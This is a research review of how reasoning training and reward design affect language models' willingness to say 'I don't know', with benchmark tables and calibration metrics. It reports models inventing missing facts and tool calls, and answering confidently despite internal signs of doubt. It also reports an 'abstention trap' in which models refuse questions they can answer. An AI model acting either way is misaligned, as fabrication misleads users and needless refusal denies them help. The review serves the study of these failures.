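| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusals** | | | | |
| UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
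| SelfAware | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| SUM | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| **Accuracy** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC23 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The repair works very well for the three larger models. It also reduces accuracy, and Shi and colleagues understate the loss when they call it minimal. Averaged over the five accuracy tests, the models lost between 2.0 and 3.6 points, and on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, they lost 3 to 10 points. AMC23 is small, but the scores average eight attempts per question, so the sampling error of each difference is at most about 4 points. Chance could explain Llama's loss of 3 points, but probably not a fall in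 all four models.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly recovered on mathematics, but with 30% SUM problems its average refusal rate reached about 90% with no clear loss of accuracy. A likely reason for the weak recovery is that training can reward a refusal only if one appears in a rollout. Each run used about 205,000 rollouts, and in the 10% mixture about 20,000 of them were for SUM problems. A model that refuses one time in a thousand would earn the reward only about 20 times in the whole run.

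The mixture also determines how much refusing pays. Suppose a share u of the questions is unanswerable and the model can't tell which ones. Refusing earns u on average. Answering earns (1 − u) × p, where p is the chance of solving a question that has an answer. Refusing therefore pays more whenever

p < u/(1 − u)

When 10% of the training questions are unanswerable, refusing is the better strategy for any question with a success rate below 11%. The cut-off rises to 43% with 30% unanswerable questions and to 100% with 50%, so at 50% a model that could not distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions would do best to refuse everything. The trained models could partly distinguish them, and lost much less accuracy than they would have by refusing everything. With 50% unanswerable questions, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct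 stayed above 50%.

The SelfAware results are harder to interpret. Training on mathematics improved refusals on factual questions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. But every SelfAware question they used was unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse all factual questions would score 100%. The five accuracy tests would not reveal this, because none of them asked for everyday facts.

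### A broader test of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions contain false premises, depend on recent events or have no agreed answer. For mathematics and science, the researchers took existing problems and deleted everything before the final question.

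Recall measured the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Asking for the dog's weight or correcting a false premise counted as abstaining, so a model could abstain without saying "I don't know". A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The judge's prompt included whether abstention was the right response to each question, which could have biased its verdicts.

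The paper's best-known result is that reasoning training lowers abstention by 24% on average, meaning percentage points. That number comes from the first two rows of this table:

| Starting model | Further training | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT on reasoning traces (s1.1) | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
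| Tülu 3 8B | RLVR | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B | RLVR | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |

The two models behind the 24-point drop had only SFT at this stage, with no reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 rows isolate the effect of RLVR, because its developers also released the model from just before that stage. In those rows, recall fell by only 1 or 2 points. Kirichenko and colleagues say that RLVR degrades abstention, and recall did fall, but by less than their wording suggests.

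Tülu 3's reinforcement stage was also mild, raising accuracy by a point at most, so a longer run could harm abstention more. Yet OpenAI's o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%. The two are separate products, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, but heavy reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to make a model poor at abstaining.

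### Most of the drop can come before reinforcement learning

A model should also abstain when a question has an answer that it doesn't know. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, counted how many questions different models left unattempted on two factual tests, SimpleQA and FreshQA:

| Model family | Instruction-tuned | After SFT on reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
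| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 (V3) | – | 81 (R1) |

The reinforcement-trained Qwen models, DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B, started from the supervised models in the middle column. The last step in each Qwen row therefore shows that reinforcement learning added almost nothing. Tu and colleagues reprint these counts and accept that the loss of abstention is not unique to RLVR.

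The models compared in the middle column are less closely matched, because DeepSeek made its supervised models from Qwen's base versions, not the instruction-tuned ones. To check whether this mattered, Zeng and colleagues tested two models that started from instruction-tuned versions. The number of unattempted questions still fell, from 2,492 to 43 for one model and from 1,107 to 78 for the other.

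The 14-billion-parameter reasoning models answered about 1,000 questions that the instruction-tuned model had left unanswered, but got 2–3% of them right. DeepSeek-R1 got 11.4% of its extra attempts right.

These counts don't rule out the reward as a cause. Supervised finetuning left so few abstentions that reinforcement learning had few to remove. The supervised models were also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so if a binary reward taught R1 to answer everything, they could have learned to do the same from R1.

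### Invented tools

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools, such as a clock or a search engine. If the right tool is missing, the correct response is to say so. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that each required a specific tool, covering 296 tools in total. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model failed if it made up a tool and its output, or tried to use the irrelevant one.

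They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks in two ways. The data, reward and settings were the same, but only one version had to write out its reasoning before acting:

| Training | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

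Yin and colleagues attribute the large difference to the reasoning step, not to reinforcement learning in general. The comparison partly supports this, because both runs used the same reward. But the run with reasoning also learned far more, as its task reward shows. A model that has got much better at using tools might call them too readily whether or not it reasons first. Comparing the two runs at the same task reward would help separate these explanations.

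Other results also point to reasoning as a cause. The model invented tools more often after the researchers trained it only on GSM8K, which involves no tools. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 also invented tools more often, and the rate for the Qwen version rose from 34.8% to 74.3% when no tool was available. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off, so the same weights can be tested both ways. Turning it on raised Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when the available tool was irrelevant, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when there was no tool, so a reasoning model can have a low failure rate.

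In a similar test in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer. Its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or got worse, depending on the dataset. More reasoning effort had no consistent effect for o1.

Yin and colleagues first instructed their trained model not to use tools that weren't provided, which barely helped. They then finetuned it on pairs of responses to prefer admitting that it lacked a tool over inventing a call. Its failure rate when no tool was available fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its task reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. They call this trade-off unavoidable, but trying two remedies isn't enough to show that.

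### How much of the harm comes from the reward

A binary reward can reduce abstention without imitation. This happened in all four of Shi and colleagues' models, and the search agents of Yang and colleagues lost most of their abstentions in the same way. But the largest drops in *AbstentionBench* and in the counts of unattempted questions came with supervised finetuning, which used no reward. In models that had already had supervised training, the reinforcement stage alone changed abstention by 1 or 2 points in Tülu 3 and by at most 13 questions in the Qwen models.

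The two methods probably have the same effect because their data is alike. Worked solutions to solvable problems end in an answer, as do rewarded rollouts, so neither kind of training gives a model much practice at stopping without one. The SUM repair supports this explanation. Shi and colleagues kept the algorithm but changed a tenth of the questions and what counted as a correct response to them, and reinforcement learning then taught three of the four models to refuse. Because imitation does the same damage, it would be wrong to blame the whole 24-point drop on RLVR, but RLVR is still not harmless.

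### Signs of doubt that don't reach the answer

A model might answer an unsolvable problem because it missed the flaw, or answer even though its reasoning had already exposed the flaw. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the second case in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and two were Qwen3 models. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable SUM problems. The Qwen3 models did best.

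The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the question. Other times they never finished. One model was given a problem about an operation that was never defined. Even after noting that information might be missing, it kept returning to the same sentence with "Wait, but the problem says" until it ran out of tokens.

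The researchers interrupted these failed attempts at many points and made the model answer at once. In more than half of the unfinished attempts, at least one interruption produced a correct "I don't know". This happened less often when the model had gone on to invent an answer. Since the model could have said "I don't know" by chance, the researchers also asked it why the question was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. That is a leading question, though, because it reveals that the problem has a flaw.

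They also trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the models' internal activity. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and in most cases passed 80% by the end. The probes could be detecting o3-mini's rewriting style instead of the missing information, but the wording is there from the start, so style alone would not explain why accuracy kept rising.

The most practical evidence comes from a fix that requires no retraining. Liu and colleagues monitored the internal signal while a model reasoned and encouraged it to abstain when the signal indicated an unanswerable question. For the weakest model, a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, abstention on SUM rose from 17% to 61%, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by only a point. Most of the new abstentions came with a correct explanation. The model's computation therefore contained usable information about solvability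 that its answers had not reflected. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, which often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite final answer.

These experiments describe finished models. They don't show whether training weakened the link between doubt and the answer or whether it was always weak.

### Disagreement about factual errors

It is less clear whether reasoning training makes models get more facts wrong. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two factual tests, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The four models that had supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning were all more accurate than their counterparts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models with only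 one of the two stages mostly did worse than their counterparts. MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning alone.

Li and Ng (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. In all six pairs of models they tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and V3, the reasoning model hallucinated more than its counterpart. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, treats the question as open.

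Part of the conflict comes from the choice of models and tests. Four of the six reasoning models in Li and Ng's comparison had only been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Yao and colleagues also found losses in models of that kind. For R1 itself, Li and Ng used tests of common misconceptions and a task of choosing the correct one of two answers, while Yao and colleagues tested recall of facts.

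The figures from Yao and colleagues also have weaknesses. The Qwen3-32B figures compare one model with its thinking mode on and off, so they show the effect of thinking, not of training. MiMo's collapse is also too large to be simple forgetting. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only with reinforcement learning tended to repeat flawed reasoning or give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

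Accuracy counts abstentions and errors alike, but the results from Zeng and colleagues allow a rough separation. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, R1's accuracy was 8.3 points higher than V3's, or about 360 more correct answers. R1 left 399 fewer questions unattempted across both tests, so the number of wrong answers hardly changed. At 32 billion parameters, the supervised model left 2,416 fewer questions unattempted but gave only about 90 more correct answers, so it made about 2,300 more errors. Answering more often did much more harm in this smaller model, which, unlike R1, had not gained knowledge or become better at recalling it.

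### Abstention in the models of late 2026

The open models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. For current systems, the best public figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. All the questions have answers, so the test measures whether a model abstains when it doesn't know, not whether it notices an unanswerable question.

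Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as zero. Its hallucination rate is easy to misread. It isn't the share of all answers that are wrong, but the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Three invented models show how the measures differ:

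| Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 40 |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 50% | 55 |
| 10% | 1% | 89% | 1% | 9 |

The third model knows very little but has by far the lowest hallucination rate. This happens in practice too. In one set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

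When the test came out in November 2025, even the leading models had net scores only slightly above 0. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached the top score of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. In version 1.1 of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, which means they almost always abstain or give a partial answer when they can't give the right one.

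High accuracy and frequent abstention do not always go together. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies that about 24% of its answers were wrong and that it abstained or was partly right on only about 9% of questions. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly three-quarters of the time.

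## Rewards that pay for saying "I don't know"

The most direct way to restore abstention is to give "I don't know" its own reward. The usual three-way reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Developers can move this threshold by changing the penalty for wrong answers or the reward for abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

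### Three rewards in one group

With these values, the mean reward in a group of eight is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 8. These are the advantages when one of the eight rollouts abstains:

| Right | Wrong | Group mean | Advantage if right | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.875 | none in group | +2.65 | −0.38 |
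| 1 | 6 | −0.625 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.125 | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.375 | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 7 | 0 | +0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | none in group |

An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when the mean reward is negative, which happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. With one right answer and six wrong ones, the update reinforces abstaining, but it reinforces the right answer more strongly. With five right and two wrong, the update makes abstaining less likely. The model thus learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labeling those questions.

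Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, saw the share of abstentions rise during training in groups that contained only errors and abstentions, and fall in groups with at least one right answer.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that the three-way reward fixes the break-even point at 50% however hard the questions are. It proposes an abstention reward that depends on the model's estimated success rate, which is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This strengthens the incentive to abstain below 50% and to answer above it, but the break-even point doesn't move because answering and abstaining still have the same expected reward at 50%.

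### What the three-way reward changes

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, once with a binary reward and once with the three-way reward. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, both from memory and with retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets, with the binary reward first:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained, three-way reward |
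|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 37% → 31% | 63% → 21% | 49% |
| Llama, with documents | 52% → 44% | 48% → 19% | 37% |
| Qwen, from memory | 29% → 19% | 71% → 13% | 69% |
| Qwen, with documents | 48% → 38% | 50% → 15% | 48% |

Only the reward differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that the third value caused the abstentions. It also lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 points. The paper describes the method as improving accuracy. This is true for Llama with documents when compared with the untrained model (38%), but the binary reward improved accuracy more.

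The abstentions were also mostly appropriate. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time and got the rest wrong, while the version trained with a binary reward got nearly all of them wrong.

### Changing the price of an abstention

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the one for abstaining. If that reward is r, the break-even point is (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, to which they added "I don't know":

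| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At a reward of −0.5, neither model abstained. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so guessing is no worse on average than abstaining. Qwen's abstentions then rose gradually, while Granite's jumped from 7% to 78% and then to 100%. With only about 100 test questions, the standard error is up to 5 points, but Granite's jump is far too large to be noise.

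### How a model comes to refuse everything

A model that abstains on every question makes no errors but is useless. *KARL* calls this the abstention trap and traces it to the first row of the group table. Early in training on the factual questions in Natural Questions, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only errors and abstentions, so they pushed the model to abstain. In the run with the smallest batches, 64 questions per step, the model soon abstained every time. All rewards were then equal, so training had no signal to correct this.

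Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why refusal can spread even to questions that the model can answer. Suppose the model gets 90% right on the easy 30% of questions and 10% right on the rest, and that a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −3. Answering then scores an average of 0.6 on easy questions and −2.6 on hard ones, or −1.64 overall. Until the model learns to tell easy questions from hard ones, updates mostly reduce its general tendency to answer, including on easy questions.

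The KL penalty for drifting from the starting model does not reliably prevent this. If P is the model's chance of answering, the effects of both the reward and the penalty on its tendency to answer are multiplied by P(1 − P). At P = 0.1%, both effects are about 250 times weaker than at 50%, so the model stays near total refusal for a long time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative values toward 0, which looks like steady improvement to a developer who watches only that curve.

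Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of questions on which answering everything lost points overall. On 500 new questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In control runs that ignored the rewards on the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that those rewards caused the collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

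The researchers designed the mixture to produce this outcome, and their models' first token determined whether they answered or refused, so ordinary runs may behave differently. They suggest that *TruthRL* avoided collapse because answering did not lose points on its training data. That explanation fits Llama when it was given documents, since it was right on 49% of CRAG questions and wrong on 44% before training. It does not fit Qwen answering from memory, which was wrong more often than right and still did not collapse.

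### Models that never try abstaining

Training can also fail in the opposite way, when the model abstains too rarely for the reward to reinforce abstaining. When Jha and colleagues moved from multiple choice to MATH problems, Granite abstained on 0.03% of them before training. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained, and it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong.

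Jha and colleagues then finetuned the model before starting reinforcement learning, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. The resulting model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. They consider this a good tradeoff compared with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points but also reduced right answers by 31.

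*KARL* tries to avoid both failures by estimating during training which questions the model can answer. If any rollout in the group is right, the question counts as solvable, and abstentions and errors both score −1. If none is right, an abstention scores +1 and an error −1. This reward discourages attempts less than the three-way reward does. In a group with one abstention and seven independent attempts, it starts to discourage abstaining, on average, once the success rate passes about 22%, compared with 50% under the three-way reward.

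Wei and colleagues had tried something similar with fixed labels. Before training, they sampled 256 answers per question and labeled the questions that the model never got right. They then rewarded the model for abstaining on those questions. Adding this to the three-way reward did not help, perhaps because the labels did not change as the model learned.

*KARL* also splits training into two stages. The first uses the binary reward on some of the questions, to build up accuracy before the model becomes cautious, and the second uses the new reward on all of them. The share matters a great deal, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions show:

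| Binary reward in the first stage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| On no questions | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| On half of them | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| On all of them | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |

In the last row, the first stage removed abstentions so completely that none appeared in the second stage for the reward to reinforce.

### Paying for the missing fact

When a user leaves out a fact that the question depends on, such as a dog's weight, answering "I don't know" doesn't help much. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore gives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if the model correctly identifies what is missing, as judged by a small verifier model. On answerable questions, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

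That last value reverses the three-way reward. A model that knows it cannot solve an answerable problem still gets a higher reward for guessing than for abstaining. If it has no chance of solving the problem, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the problem is more than 50% likely to be unanswerable, or more than 77% if the model cannot name what is missing. The method therefore teaches a model to recognize flawed questions, but not to admit that it doesn't know an answer.

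Liang and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples and then ran GRPO with about 30% unanswerable problems. On their own test:

| Version | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| Full method | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
| No unanswerable training problems | 68% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
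| No finetuning on examples | 53% | 13% | 65% | 9% |
| No reward for naming what is missing | 56% | 17% | 65% | 50% |

The paper says that the method preserves performance on answerable questions. This is true relative to the starting model, but the trained model scored 10 points lower than the version trained without unanswerable problems. The model learned to name the missing fact mostly from the examples, since removing the extra 0.7 reward lowered its score on that skill by only 5 points. The penalty for needless abstention mattered more, because without it the model abstained on 36% of answerable questions.

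### A threshold set by the user

All these methods train the model to a fixed level of caution, although a doctor and a quiz player may want different levels. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to set the level in the prompt. For each training question, they drew a confidence threshold at random, told the model to answer only if its confidence was higher, and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The threshold hardly changed how often the model abstained, and the model abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where errors carried no penalty. They attributed this to the noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

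He and colleagues found a more specific cause in the division by the standard deviation, which usually cancels the size of the penalty and so hides the threshold. Che and colleagues work out an extreme case in which seven of eight rollouts abstain and one answers. The answer gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty, so training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%.

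Without the division, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate an update, because a threshold of 99% needs a penalty of 99. He and colleagues solved this by gradually shrinking all three rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. On eight tests, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-4B-Base's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the requested 90%. When they restored the division, the model again ignored the threshold, which directly supports their explanation.

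Wu and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to state a numerical confidence, and used ordinary software to withhold any answer whose confidence fell below the user's threshold. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, with the threshold at 50%, the system either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary training. With no threshold, the model was slightly more accurate than the ordinarily trained version (39.5% against 36.1%), so the method need not reduce accuracy.

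### Errors avoided per right answer lost

Some of these papers also trained the same model with a binary reward, so it is possible to calculate how many errors each method avoided for every right answer it lost. The last column gives the ratio for a model that withholds the binary version's answers at random:

| Model and test | Method | Abstained | Errors avoided per right answer lost | At random |
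|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, four sets from memory | *TruthRL* | 49% | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama, four sets with documents | *TruthRL* | 37% | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, four sets from memory | *TruthRL* | 69% | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, four sets with documents | *TruthRL* | 48% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | Three-way, rerun in *KARL* | 54% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | *KARL* | 41% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
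| Qwen, Natural Questions | Three-way, rerun in *KARL* | 83% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | *KARL* | 50% | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Every method beat withholding answers at random. *KARL* looks better than the three-way reward, but it also abstained less, and a model's first abstentions lose the fewest right answers per error avoided because it can drop its worst guesses first. In Wei and colleagues' test of different abstention rewards, this tradeoff worsened quickly. On CRAG with documents, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 avoided about seven errors per right answer lost, while raising it again to +0.5 avoided only 0.6 errors per right answer lost.

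A fair comparison therefore has to hold the share of answered questions fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They compared the three-way reward with leaving the model untrained and withholding the answers that looked least reliable. One way to find those answers is semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

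The two approaches were equally good at choosing which questions to decline. The untrained models would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the *TruthRL* models declined, and 84.6% of those declined using semantic entropy. The trained models still made fewer errors, because training had also improved their answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and used a probe of their internal activity to withhold doubtful answers afterwards. When the two methods answered the same share of questions, 26.0% of the answers were wrong with the probe, compared with 26.9% with the three-way reward.

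The difference is small, and it came from one model, Qwen3-8B, across three abstention rewards. But withholding answers after training lets developers adjust the threshold at any time. Retraining with abstention rewards from −0.5 to +0.5 changed the share of answered questions by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases, yet Granite jumped from 0% to 100%. The abstention reward is therefore an unreliable control, since changing it can have little effect or a very large one.

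### Outside the training domain

A model that learns to abstain on one kind of question often abstains on others too, sometimes including ones it could have answered. After training on CRAG, Llama abstained on only 2.7% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. But *KARL* reports that with the three-way reward, Llama's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, fell from 64% to 53% while its abstentions rose from 2% to 28%. With *KARL*'s own reward, accuracy fell by only 2 points.

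*KARL*'s advantage was less consistent on biomedical questions. With *KARL*, Llama avoided 3.0 errors for each right answer it lost, compared with 1.1 with the three-way reward. For Qwen, the ratio was about 1 with either.

*Abstain-R1* raised abstention on unanswerable questions in two unfamiliar tests. In the first, abstention rose from 30% to 40%, while accuracy on answerable questions stayed at about 53%. In the second, SelfAware, it rose from 82% to 91%, but only unanswerable questions were scored, so the gain may partly reflect a model that also declines more questions it could answer.

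Obscure facts are the hardest case. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, where it could correctly answer only 6% of the questions. With a threshold of 50%, it gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one 54% of the time, up from 14% before training. Refusing every question would have scored 94%, yet they call what the model learned a transferable skill. On a verified version of the test, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by He and colleagues answered less often when asked for more certainty, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was on average 38 points below the requested level, compared with 39 points after ordinary binary training.

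## How training changes the model's confidence

Withholding doubtful answers works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that RLVR leaves models systematically overconfident, because rewarding correctness does not produce calibration. Other studies find that reasoning models express their confidence better than ordinary ones. The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things.

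### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a model answers that the primes below 20 sum to 77. One measure of its confidence is the probability it assigns to "77" when it writes the answer. A second is the confidence it states, such as "I am 95% sure". A third is agreement among samples, which is the share of its responses to the same question that give the same answer. If 35 of 50 responses end in 77, agreement is 70%.

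These measures of confidence can differ for the same answer. A model might reach 77 in only 70% of its responses, yet each time state a confidence of 95% and give the final "77" a probability above 99%. Measuring stated confidence requires only the model's text, so researchers can do it even when the model's internal probabilities are hidden. Measuring how often the model's answers agree requires many responses to each question.

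### Calibration error and ranking

Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions and states one of three confidence levels each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | +0.20 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +0.15 |
| 55% | 10 | 7 | 70% | −0.15 |

ECE weights the size of each gap by the group's share of the answers:

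ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.18

Positive calibration error (PCE) counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it measures only overconfidence. Here that excludes the last group and gives a PCE of 0.165.

Researchers use AUROC to measure how well a user can tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence, which neither number measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get higher confidence. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers in the example form 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 729 of them and the two are tied in 912, so AUROC is (729 + 456)/2,100 ≈ 0.56.

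A model can have a good ECE and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE of zero if it stated 70% confidence every time, although its confidence would be useless for choosing between answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and found that the models' confidence ranked answers fairly well, with average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81, but that its level was wrong, with ECEs of 0.11 to 0.26.

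### More accurate, but always certain

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured a model's stated confidence before and after ordinary RLVR. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both relevant ones for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. A well-calibrated model should therefore have been much less sure of some answers than of others. They asked the model for its confidence only during testing, and training did not reward it for stating one.

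They also trained a second copy on mathematics problems. The table shows results before and after training. The implied average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which is right if the model was overconfident in nearly every group:

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Six other tests (out of domain) | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% | 0.54 → 0.50 |
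| Mathematics, second copy | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 95% → 99% | 0.56 → 0.47 |

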